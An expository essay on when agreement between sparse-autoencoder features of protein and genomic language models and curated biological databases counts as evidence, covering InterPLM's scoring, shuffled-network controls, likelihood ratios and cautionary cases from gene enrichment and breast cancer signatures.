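# When does matching a known mechanism validate an interpretability finding?

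## How interpretability findings are compared with known mechanisms

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numbers automatically, and nobody records what each one is for, so researchers search the network for parts with a recognisable meaning. They then have to distinguish genuine parts from patterns that their own method of analysis created. A common check is to compare a finding with something already known from another source, such as a protein database entry or a textbook algorithm, and to treat a match as evidence for the finding. Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Many examples come from biology, where large curated databases make the check easy.

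In a typical case, *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compares a feature with known binding sites. The feature comes from ESM-2, a protein language model, which is a network trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. It is active on a few amino acids in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The database Swiss-Prot has no binding-site labels for most of these proteins, but it does for one. In that protein, the labelled amino acids, which bind a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion, are right beside those on which the feature is active. Simon and Zou use the feature to suggest where the binding sites are in the unlabelled proteins, but say the suggestions need further validation.

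When a feature activates at residues that a database lists as a binding site, researchers may infer that the feature is real. Whether this inference holds depends on what "real" means and on how often a meaningless feature would activate at the same residues.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Each layer of ESM-2 turns each residue of a protein into a list of numbers, called its activations. In the version that Simon and Zou studied, the list has 320 numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, or a single unit, that someone claims represents one concept. Single units are poor candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts must share units.

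A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Each d is a direction, each coefficient f(x) is the strength of that direction for the given input, and b is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most coefficients at zero, either by penalizing their size or by limiting how many can be active. A feature "fires" when its coefficient is above zero. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a large sparse autoencoder built on the protein model ESMC. It expands 2,560 activations per residue into 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active at each residue.

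The SAE is trained without biological labels, so a later match between one of its features and a label such as "binding site" looks impressive. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which changes which features are available to match. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, a small dictionary may hold one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

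A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out one task. Standard examples are edge detectors in image models and the mechanisms language models use to copy a word from earlier in the text. There is more to get wrong in a claim about a circuit than in a claim about a feature, because it describes how several parts produce a result together rather than what a single direction represents.

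### What the reference records contain

Reference knowledge is the external record a researcher checks a finding against. These records differ a good deal in the kind of claim a single entry contains.

Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the public protein database UniProt, had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Each entry summarises what biologists know about one protein. An expert curator evaluates that information, but it may come from an experiment or a computational prediction, as Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) explain in *UniProt*. UniProt applies the binding-site label to the site for any chemical group. Users can trace each statement to a publication, a rule for transferring annotations or an algorithm, according to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases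 for data integration*. The source matters because, if a label came from a rule that recognises a sequence pattern, a feature that matches the label may have picked up the same pattern, without any experiment on that protein supporting either the label or the feature.

The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary for what genes do. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in three groups: molecular functions (what a gene's product does), cellular components (where it does it) and biological processes (the larger programme it contributes to). An annotation links one gene product to one term, and about 1.14 million annotations are based on experiments. Very few of these entries describe a mechanism in the ordinary sense, so most of the "known mechanisms" available for matching are labels. For example, an annotation that a protein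 takes part in DNA replication doesn't specify what the protein acts on or what acts on it. The Gene Ontology Consortium also builds causal models that link activities by their effects on one another, and it had 1,571 of them in July 2025.

TRRUST comes closer to cause and effect. It pairs transcription factors (proteins that control the activity of genes) with the genes they regulate. To build it, Han, Shim and colleagues (*TRRUST*, 2015) ran a text-mining program over about 20 million abstracts and read the most promising sentences by hand. They accepted 8,015 pairs, and for about 60% of them they could record whether the factor activates or represses its target. The second version has 8,444 human pairs for 800 factors, according to *Mechanisms of cellular senescence combined with molecular docking strategies*. Humans have roughly 2,000 transcription factors, so many are missing. *Discovery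 of Novel Pain Regulators Through Integration of Cross‐Species High‐Throughput Data* describes the contents as highly reliable but the coverage as probably low.

The result of a comparison can depend on which record of known mechanisms a researcher uses. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. It reports much agreement with records of which genes belong together, but little with records of which genes control others.

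For some tasks, the reference is an algorithm or a set of rules. Researchers have checked features against the state of the board in chess and Othello, where the rules determine every label and none is missing. An algorithm also has intermediate steps, so researchers can compare a whole circuit with it step by step.

A finding matches an entry in one of these records when their measured agreement passes a set cut-off. Simon and Zou require an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of residues where the feature fires that carry the label) with recall (the share of labelled regions that the feature finds). In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) compared SAE features with motifs, which are short functional stretches of protein. They required a feature to rank a residue inside the motif above a residue outside it more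 than 90% of the time. They left out motifs with fewer than 20 verified residues because, with 40,960 features, one might fit such a small motif by chance.

Even a strong match can mislead researchers about what a feature represents. One feature in Hou and colleagues' study matches 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. It is active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end and in 39% of randomly sampled proteins. A researcher who had checked only one of these motifs would have given the feature far too narrow a name.

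### Three claims that a match may support

The weakest claim is that the network's activations contain enough information to identify which residues belong to a binding site. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so its predictions would change without it. An even stronger claim is that the network uses this particular feature or circuit to make its predictions, rather than another part that carries the same information.

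A model can contain information about a known mechanism without using it. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have attention weights that govern how much each position draws on every other. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in protein models up to 51% of attention falls on binding sites, compared with a background frequency of 4.8%. This is good evidence that the models contain information about binding sites. But the same review cautions that attention weights are correlative, and that agreement with protein structure does not prove the model relies on structure for its predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for measuring one thing and claiming another, as when a researcher measures that a concept can be read off the activations and reports that the network computes it.

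Testing whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting a feature's coefficient to zero, and measures how the network's output changes. If a behaviour disappears, the feature was necessary for it under the tested conditions, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that another feature might compensate on different inputs, and that the intervention can push the network into states it never normally enters. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the feature is unused, because networks often contain redundant pathways that take over when one fails. To show that the behaviour depends on this feature in particular, the researcher also has to remove comparable features and find that doing so has less effect.

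### How far a match should change a belief

Probability theory has a standard measure for the strength of a piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio. For a match it is

likelihood ratio = P(match, if the finding is real) ÷ P(match, if the finding is an artefact)

and Bayes' rule makes the odds after seeing the match equal to the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a real binding-site feature would match the database with probability 0.9, and an artefact would match with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a match raises a researcher's confidence that the feature is real from 50% to only 53%. If an artefact would match with probability only 0.02, the ratio is 45, and the same match raises confidence from 50% to about 98%, or from 10% to 83%. A report of the match alone is therefore not enough to judge how strongly it supports the finding, because that also depends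 on how often artefacts would match.

A match can be strong evidence even when real features often fail to match, provided that artefacts match much less often. If gaps in the database mean that a real feature matches only 30% of the time, and an artefact matches 2% of the time, a match is still fifteen times as likely from a real feature as from an artefact. With rates of 90% and 80%, a match would be only about 1.1 times as likely from a real feature, which is much weaker evidence.

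To estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, researchers use a null model, a procedure that generates the matches to expect if the claimed structure were absent. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins. In one of its SAEs, 13.7% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot label, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. If the untrained dictionary fairly represents artefacts, and the trained features are a mixture of real ones and artefacts, then the real ones must match at least 13.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 12, which is respectable, but this comparison tests only whether arbitrary directions would have matched as well. Using a network with random weights, or one stopped halfway through training, would test a different doubt and could give a different number.

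Results from language models are less informative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The scores are not probabilities, so their ratio is not a likelihood ratio. Still, a high score is little evidence that an SAE learned its directions, because SAEs score almost the same whether or not they were free to learn them. The ESMC dictionary is a limiting case. A team of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of every feature in it, 2,984 of them as ligand-binding sites, so having a description is no evidence that a feature is real.

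The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested, since "artefact" means something different for each. A feature's match with binding sites may have a ratio of 45 against the possibility that the agreement is a coincidence. The same match has a ratio close to 1 against the possibility that the network contains the information but ignores it, because the researcher computes the match from only the activations and the labels. A feature with the same activations would match equally well whether or not the later layers used it.

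### The precedent of enrichment analysis

Geneticists have long relied on this kind of inference. An experiment gives them a list of genes, for example those more active in diseased tissue, and they check whether a label, such as a Gene Ontology term, occurs more often in the list than in a background set of all the genes that could have appeared on it. That excess is called enrichment, and a standard formula gives the probability that chance alone would produce it. An interpretability researcher who collects the proteins on which a feature fires and looks for over-represented labels is doing the same calculation, often with the same databases, so the same problems apply. The result depends on the background set, and testing thousands of labels creates thousands of chances for a false positive. *Genome, transcriptome and proteome* (Manzoni, Kia and colleagues, 2016) adds that an analysis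 is only as complete as its reference database, and that in very large data sets almost any result will eventually pass the usual significance tests. The databases also change. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology dropped 4,173 terms in three years, and that restricting the human annotations to a reviewed set sharply cuts the number of enriched terms while keeping the relevant ones.

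There are three positions on what a match shows. The first is that agreement with independent knowledge is evidence for a finding, because a method that found only noise would be unlikely to match binding sites repeatedly. The second is that agreement is too easy to obtain, since random or barely trained systems can produce results that look nearly as good. The third, defended in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), is that a well-controlled match shows an association, but only an intervention on the network can show a mechanism.

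## The case that agreement with known mechanisms is evidence

Researchers who treat a match with a known mechanism as evidence reason like a chemist who tests a new instrument on a sample of known composition. If the reading is right, the chemist has some reason to trust the instrument on samples that nobody has analysed. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder feature for zinc fingers shows that the method can find something real without labels, although biologists already knew about zinc fingers and learn nothing new about proteins from it. That makes the method's less familiar features easier to believe.

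*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* relies on this reasoning. It describes an SAE for a protein model that predicts how well nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. Some of the features associated with high heat resistance fire on disulfide bonds and on a group of residues called the VHH tetrad, which biologists already knew to be stabilising. Some also fire on previously uncharacterised residues, which the study proposes as candidate stabilisers. These candidates are credible mainly because the same analysis picked out the disulfide bonds. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise propose using SAE features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

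The argument is stronger when the labels are independent of the network. Swiss-Prot's curators work from publications and sequence rules and never see a network's activations, while ESM-2 was trained on sequences alone. If a feature and a label mark the same residues, neither can have been copied from the other. The match may still have a common cause, since residues essential to a protein's function change little over evolution, and both a network and a curator's rule can detect the resulting pattern. Proponents of the argument can accept this, because that pattern is what they hope the network has learned.

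This independence is lost when the SAE is trained on the annotations. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this by training each of a set of reserved features to predict one biological concept. That may well produce cleaner features for controlling a model. But when those features match the annotations, the match shows that the training worked, and is no longer independent evidence that the protein model had organised its knowledge that way.

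A match is also less likely to happen by chance when the label is rare and narrow. If a label covers one residue in a thousand, a feature that fires on random residues will be right about one time in a thousand. One feature reported by Hou and colleagues marks the short stretch where an enzyme called Csk attaches a phosphate group to certain proteins. In a small sample of 12 proteins, the feature ranks a residue inside that stretch above one outside it 97% of the time, and it fires most strongly on the tyrosine that receives the phosphate. An artefact might fire in the right region, but it is much less likely to peak on the one residue that matters.

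### How InterPLM scored its features

Most of the protein studies below either take their scoring from Simon and Zou or respond to it. They used the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs on activations from a pool of 5 million proteins and kept one, which had 10,240 features. They then compared these features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, including binding sites, short motifs, chemically modified residues and domains (sections of a protein that form a structural or functional unit).

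The score for one feature and one concept works as follows:

1. Rescale the feature so that its highest activation across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins is 1.
2. Choose a threshold (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8) and count the feature as "on" at every residue above it.
3. Calculate precision per residue (the share of "on" residues that carry the label).
4. Calculate recall per domain: of the labelled regions, the share that contain at least one residue where the feature is on.
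5. Combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and keep the threshold that gives the highest F1.

The fourth step is unusual because it counts recall per domain, while the standard method would count it per residue, like precision. Simon and Zou illustrate this with a feature for tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The feature fires on two conserved positions in the recombinase domain. In the 45 test proteins with this domain, the feature never fires outside the domain, so its precision is perfect. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so firing on two gives a recall per residue of only 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. By that measure, this very reliable detector would count as a failure. Because it fires at least once in all 45 domains, its recall per domain and the resulting F1 are both 1.0.

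With a cut-off of 0.5, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matching features per layer, covering up to 143 concepts. When they scored the network's own units the same way, at most 46 per layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

The figure of 2,548 is somewhat uncertain. Simon and Zou's methods section describes counting feature–concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts would be counted twice. They also state that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features, which would be fewer than 2,048. *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 for the same comparison.

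A bigger problem with the comparison is that a layer has only 320 units, while its SAE has 10,240 features. The 46 matching units are 14% of the layer and the 2,548 matching features are 25% of the SAE, so the SAE's advantage as a share is less than twofold, not 55-fold. The number of concepts covered (143 for the SAE, 15 for the units) is a better measure because it counts each concept once, however many features match it, but the SAE's larger pool of candidates helps it here too. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the SAE separates concepts that the units mix together. It is weaker evidence that the matches are not accidental, and Simon and Zou had better tests for that.

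### Does recall per domain make matching too easy?

Counting recall per domain loosens the test, because a feature only has to fire once in a domain to count as detecting it. If a feature fires at random on 5% of all residues, the chance that it fires at least once in a domain of 180 residues is 1 − 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about 99.99%. It would therefore have almost perfect recall for every long domain in the database, even though its firing is unrelated to any of them.

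Even with a recall of 1, a random feature would need precision above one third to match a label, because otherwise its F1 would not exceed 0.5. Its precision is the share of all residues that carry the label. The test set had 25,000 proteins and only 45 of these recombinase domains, so a random feature's precision and F1 would both be close to zero. The adjustment therefore doesn't let random features match rare labels. It could let them match a label that covers more than a third of all residues in long stretches, but few of the 433 concepts are likely to be that common.

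The adjustment does make a match less precise. Simon and Zou describe three related features that all match the label for TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring feature is specific to these receptors. The other two also pass the cut-off, but they respond to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so the label is too narrow for them.

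The opposite error also occurs, when a feature for part of a domain gets the name of the whole domain. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, examined four features labelled "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" and found that each fires on a different part of the domain. Similarly, *RumiFold* reports that most of its labelled features detect a protein family or domain but fire on only a few residues of each member. A match under this score is good evidence that a feature fires inside a certain kind of domain, but it doesn't establish whether the feature represents that domain or, for example, a helix at one end of it.

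Some indirect evidence suggests that long labels are easier to match. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied the same score to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters. The features matched about 76% of 256 domains, but only 14% to 16% of 37 short motifs. Length could explain this gap, but domains also leave a larger and more regular pattern in sequences, which a network might learn better. A better test would compare each concept's score with the score that random features get for the same concept. Ordinary recall wouldn't settle the question, because it penalises long domains.

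### The held-out proteins and the shuffled network

With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, Simon and Zou had about 22 million scores to choose from in each layer, and some of those would be high by luck. They therefore split the 50,000 proteins at random into two halves, selected the feature–concept pairs that scored above 0.5 in the validation half, and counted only those that scored above 0.5 again in the test half. A pair that scored well in the first half by luck would be unlikely to do so again in the second.

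This works only if the halves are independent. Proteins come in families whose members have similar sequences, and Simon and Zou don't describe keeping relatives in the same half. A feature that fits some members of a family by chance in one half will tend to fit their relatives in the other. *From conservation scores to language models* describes the "gold standard" as grouping proteins by similarity, then assigning each whole group to one side of the split.

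Simon and Zou also used Swiss-Prot to decide which of the 20 SAEs to keep for each layer. On a fifth of the validation half, they took the F1 of each SAE's best feature for each concept and kept the SAE with the highest average. So although the SAEs were trained without labels, the published ones are those that matched the labels best. The scores on the test half are fair for the chosen SAEs, because those proteins weren't used in the selection, but they aren't typical of SAEs trained on ESM-2.

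The most persuasive part of the study is its random-weight control. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each set of weights in ESM-2, which preserves the size and spread of the weights but destroys what training had stored in their arrangement. They then trained new SAEs on the shuffled network, selected the best ones by the same rule and scored them on the same proteins. None of the features matched a biological concept, though hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid, such as glycine.

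An SAE can recover amino acids even from a shuffled network, because the network still receives the sequence as input and presumably represents each amino acid by a different set of numbers. Simon and Zou point out that this fits earlier work on randomised language models, where SAEs also picked up properties of the data. The amino acid matches also act as a positive control. The SAE found no binding sites or domains in the shuffled network, and without the amino acid matches, one could suspect that SAE training had failed on such strange activations.

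With zero matches among 10,240 features from the shuffled network, the true match rate is probably below 3 in 10,240, or 0.03%. If about 20% of the features from the trained network match, a match is probably more than 600 times as likely there. The ratio is less certain than this suggests, because features in one SAE are not independent and the control had only six training settings per layer to choose from, compared with 20 for the real network. Still, even a much smaller ratio would be strong evidence that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. It would not be evidence that a feature has the right name or that ESM-2 uses it.

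Simon and Zou tested whether some features affect the model's predictions, but they did not test the features that matched biological concepts. They chose three features that fire on every third residue in collagen-like regions, where glycine repeats at that interval. When they increased the activation of these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Increasing general glycine features affected the prediction only at the same position. They chose this test because its outcome is easy to measure. It is much less clear what the model should predict differently when a binding-site feature is increased.

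If matches reflect what a network has learned, a more capable network should have more of them. Parsan and colleagues found this when they compared two sizes of ESM-2, using the same labels and the same number of SAE features. They matched 233 of 476 concepts with the 3-billion-parameter network, and 72 or 95 with the 8-million-parameter network, depending on the type of SAE. In a revised abstract, Simon and Zou also report substantially more concepts in a 650-million-parameter version than in the smallest one. Overly lenient scoring can't easily explain this pattern, since the scoring was equally lenient for the small network. But the type of SAE also matters. On the smallest network, Parsan and colleagues' two types produced 287 and 844 matching pairs, both far below Simon and Zou's count.

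### How later studies changed the scoring

InterPLM appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025, and researchers still use its F1 score, but some now also calculate how high the score would be by chance. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this for Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. They slide the labels along each sequence, which keeps their lengths the same but misaligns them with the residues. They then search all the features again for the best match to these misplaced labels, and subtract its score from the real one. Repeating the search matters because the best of 2,048 features will score fairly well on almost any labels.

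When Jedryszek and colleagues subtracted the chance score, the scores for common concepts held up, but some of those for rare concepts did not. In these cases, the best single feature had outscored a probe, a classifier trained on the labels using all of the activations. A single feature shouldn't normally do that, and the apparent signal collapsed after the subtraction. The features had outscored the probe by chance, because each was the best of many. Jedryszek and colleagues also included amino acid identity as a positive control, and their probe recovered it with an F1 of 0.996, which confirmed that the labels and activations lined up.

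Setlur and colleagues returned to the smallest ESM-2 with stricter statistics. They took at most one protein from each group of similar sequences, so that related proteins would not count as separate evidence. For each feature, they shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times to estimate how much agreement chance would produce, and they corrected for the number of features tested. In the three layers they report, 42% to 68% of features were significantly associated with a residue-level label from the InterPro database, and 84% to 94% with the local shape of the protein chain.

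Most of the associations with shape are weak, so these high percentages support the view that matches are evidence less than they might seem to. Setlur and colleagues measured how well shape predicts where a feature fires, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01. Depending on the layer, between 82% and 95% of the features with a statistically significant association scored below 0.3. With this much data, even a slight tendency is significant, but a slight tendency is a poor reason to name a feature after a shape. Setlur and colleagues therefore concentrate on the features that score above 0.3.

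The same F1 cut-off can mean very different things in different comparisons. In Setlur and colleagues' comparison, which uses labels that apply to a whole protein, shuffled data gave a typical F1 of about 0.5. Jedryszek and colleagues, who score individual residues, found chance values near zero. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance in Setlur and colleagues' comparison, but impressive in a residue-level comparison like InterPLM's. On the whole, these changes strengthen the argument from agreement. They remove lucky and trivial matches, and the strong residue-level matches that remain are better evidence than an F1 above 0.5 alone was in 2024.

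### Using matched features to fill gaps in the database

A feature that reliably matches curators' labels may also be right about proteins they haven't labeled. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on one conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro listed a Nudix motif for the exception. A feature for peptidase S1 domains led them to another protein without a Swiss-Prot label, and again InterPro listed the domain. In both cases, the apparent false positive was probably a missing label in Swiss-Prot.

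These examples show why a match can be worth having, but they also show that the information already existed. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked why the Nudix protein had no label, whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have suggested one, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had it. If so, the feature is correct but adds nothing that a biologist couldn't get more simply. A prediction that a second database confirms is still additional evidence that the feature is real, even if it is useless as a discovery.

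Two examples cannot establish how often such predictions are right, since researchers naturally report the ones that worked. A proper check would examine every unlabelled residue or protein that a feature picks out and count how many deserve the label. Jedryszek and colleagues did this for helices and strands, two common structural elements, although they used a probe instead of an SAE feature. Of the residues that the probe called helical and Swiss-Prot did not, 90% were helical in structures predicted by AlphaFold, against 36% of unlabelled residues in general. For strands, the figures were 61% and 10%. Both results are well above the background rate, but about four in ten of the new strand labels would be wrong. The comparison also relies on AlphaFold's predictions, which are usually good but are not experimental measurements.

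Testing a feature widely can also reveal that it is less general than it seemed. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, had reported a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterial genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on a whole set of genomes. In some genomes the feature fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it fired faintly almost everywhere, or on regions unrelated to prophages. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on the same model. The feature carries information about prophages, but someone who had looked only at genomes where it fired cleanly would have trusted it too much.

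The most direct way to check a predicted binding site is to change the predicted residues and measure whether the protein still binds its target. If the change disrupts binding, that would support the annotation. It would also be better evidence for the feature than another database match, because the researcher couldn't have selected the feature for agreeing with a result that didn't exist yet.

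The calibration argument is hardest to defend for features that match nothing. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, to describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins and their activations. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, so many of the descriptions captured something. But the accuracy of a description had almost no relation to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11). Simon and Zou welcome this result because it means that features without a database match can be just as easy to describe. It also weakens the idea that matches show which features to trust, since on this test, knowing that a feature matched Swiss-Prot would hardly have helped anyone guess whether its description was accurate.

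## The case that agreement is too easy to obtain

Sceptics argue that so much is known about genes that almost any selection of them will contain something that makes sense. Most genes have some important function, and a biologist who searches the literature can usually connect even an obscure gene to a famous one. If a researcher could have told a sensible story about any selection, a sensible story about the chosen genes is no evidence that the selection is right. The same argument applies to SAE features, because every feature fires most strongly on some inputs, and a person or a language model can usually think of something those inputs have in common.

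Suppose a biologist is looking for genes that helped fruit flies adapt to Europe after they spread from Africa. Genes for cold tolerance, starvation, pigmentation, daily rhythms or resistance to insecticides would all be plausible candidates. If one gene in ten has a known link to any of these, a list of 43 random genes will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁴³, or about 99%. On average it will include about four. The biologist could then write about those and ignore the rest.

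### A scan for selection where there was none

Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, tested this on genome scans for positive selection. When a useful mutation spreads quickly through a population, the DNA around it spreads too, which leaves an unusual pattern of genetic variation. A scan searches the genome for such patterns, and researchers look up the genes near the ones it finds. If selection on those genes makes biological sense, researchers often take this as a sign that the scan worked.

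Pavlidis and colleagues scanned simulated chromosomes on which no selection had acted, so every hit was a false positive:

1. They simulated 100 data sets, each with 40 copies of the fruit fly's X chromosome. The simulated population had the history that earlier work had inferred for flies in the Netherlands, including a recent and severe drop in numbers, but no mutation in it gave any advantage.
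2. They laid the real gene map of the X chromosome over the simulated DNA.
3. They ran SweepFinder, a widely used program for detecting selection, at 10,000 evenly spaced points and kept the 0.5% with the highest scores.
4. They listed the genes within 2,000 DNA letters of these points, which gave 43 genes per data set on average.
5. They tested each list for enrichment in Gene Ontology terms, pathways, disease labels and other annotations, using the genes on the X chromosome as the background set and correcting for multiple testing.

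Of the 100 lists, 77 had at least one significant category and 64 had two or more. The average was 5.19 significant categories per list, and the maximum was 25. Pavlidis and colleagues then applied the same steps to data from real flies from North Carolina and found nine significant categories, which is above the simulated average, but at least 16 of the simulated data sets had more. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from the enrichment result whether selection had acted on the real flies, although it may well have.

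Part of the problem was the correction, which limits false positives to about 5% for each source of annotations separately, although the program draws on several sources. When Pavlidis and colleagues tested random sets of 50 genes from the X chromosome, 34% still had at least one significant category. With eight independent sources, the chance of at least one false category would be 1 − 0.95⁸, which is also 34%, so correcting each source separately may explain most of the result.

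But the random sets had only 0.5 significant categories on average, about a tenth as many as the lists from the scan. Even though no selection had acted, the scan's lists were not random. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to share their ancestry, so false hits cluster. Genes with related functions also tend to be neighbours, so one accidental cluster can add several genes with the same label. With a different statistic, whose hits were spread much more evenly, 83 of the 100 lists still had a significant category. Pavlidis and colleagues attribute this to long genes, which are more likely to contain a hit.

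An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by assuming that an artefact fires at random. A feature that represents nothing of interest may still fire on neighbouring residues or mostly in long proteins, and it will then match labels with the same pattern. Comparing it with randomly scattered firing would make those matches look more impressive than they are.

Pavlidis and colleagues also took the three highest-scoring genes from their first simulated data set and searched the literature for reasons why each might have helped flies settle in Europe. One gene's activity changes during starvation and in response to light, so it might have helped flies cope with European daylight. Another gene's protein interacts with two proteins whose genes other studies had linked to selection outside Africa. The third gene responds to infection. Each explanation cites real experiments and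 sounds reasonable, but none can be right, because the flies were simulated without selection.

The stories don't help with the likelihood ratio because nobody knows how often a biologist could explain a list of false positives. As Pavlidis and colleagues put it, "A null hypothesis for what 'makes sense' does not exist." One could estimate the rate by giving experts real and simulated lists without telling them which is which. Pavlidis and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of listing the candidate genes before the scan and then checking how often they turn up among the hits.

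The simulated population's severe drop in numbers makes false hits more common, but even with a milder drop, 85% of the data sets had a significant category. A more important limit is that any category counted as a success. A researcher who had named one category in advance would have been much less likely to find it by chance. The result therefore casts the most doubt on features that someone names by looking at their top examples, and less on Simon and Zou's matches, which had to pass a fixed score on each of two separate sets of proteins.

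### Random signatures that predict survival

The simulated scans produced false hits, but in breast cancer research, random selections of genes have produced real associations that still don't support the explanation given for them. A gene expression signature is a list of genes whose combined activity marks some process. Cancer researchers often study a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, derive a signature from it and show that the signature predicts how long patients survive. They then infer that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, compare this to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household. The correlation exists because richer countries have both, not because televisions improve health.

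Venet and colleagues used data from 295 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each signature, they summarised the activity of its genes as one number per patient, split the patients at the median and compared the survival of the two halves. They first tested three signatures with no apparent connection to cancer, and all three significantly predicted survival. These signatures described the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice, and the location of skin cells on the body.

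They then tested 1,890 signatures from a public collection that covers all of biomedicine, and 67% predicted survival at p < 0.05. Among random gene lists of the same sizes, 77% did, and 30% were significant even at p < 0.00001. Larger lists were significant more often, including more than 90% of random lists with over 100 genes.

In their main comparison, Venet and colleagues tested each of 47 published breast cancer signatures against 1,000 random signatures of the same size. They confirmed that 42 of the 47 predicted survival. But 11 of the 47 did worse than the median random signature, and only 18 ranked in the top 5% of random ones. About two would have ranked that high if the published signatures were no better than random, so as a group they do have some extra predictive power. Some of that is unsurprising, since researchers had built several of them by choosing genes that predict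 survival. For the 29 outside the top 5%, though, we can't infer anything about the mechanism from their ability to predict survival.

Most of the random signatures work because they track how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the 131 genes whose activity most closely follows PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in normal tissue. In the Dutch patients, 58% of the measured genes correlated with this index, so a random list will usually contain many of them. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for the index, most published signatures lost most of their predictive power. Other researchers had tried deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures, but this doesn't remove the signal because so many other genes also carry it.

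A stricter significance threshold won't solve this problem either. After a correction for multiple testing, 17% of individual genes still predicted survival, and most of these associations are probably real. A signature should be compared with other lists of genes rather than with no association. The same problem can arise in a network if many features vary with one broad property of the input. Many of them would then match labels that also vary with that property, and the matches would pass a strict significance test without showing that any of the features represents its label.

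### Direction of effect and replication

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), who had developed a 17-gene signature for one type of breast cancer, defended signatures against this criticism in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*. They argued that a biological signature predicts a direction, for instance that patients with high activity will do worse, while Venet and colleagues had counted an effect in either direction. They estimated that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random signatures that pass, and halve it again for signatures that combine genes with increased activity and genes with decreased activity.

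The two reductions help less than they seem to, because they also lower the share of random signatures that should pass by chance. If 77% of random signatures pass without a required direction, about 19% would pass after both reductions, but the share that should pass by chance would fall by the same factor, from 5% to just over 1%. Random signatures would still pass about 15 times as often as they should.

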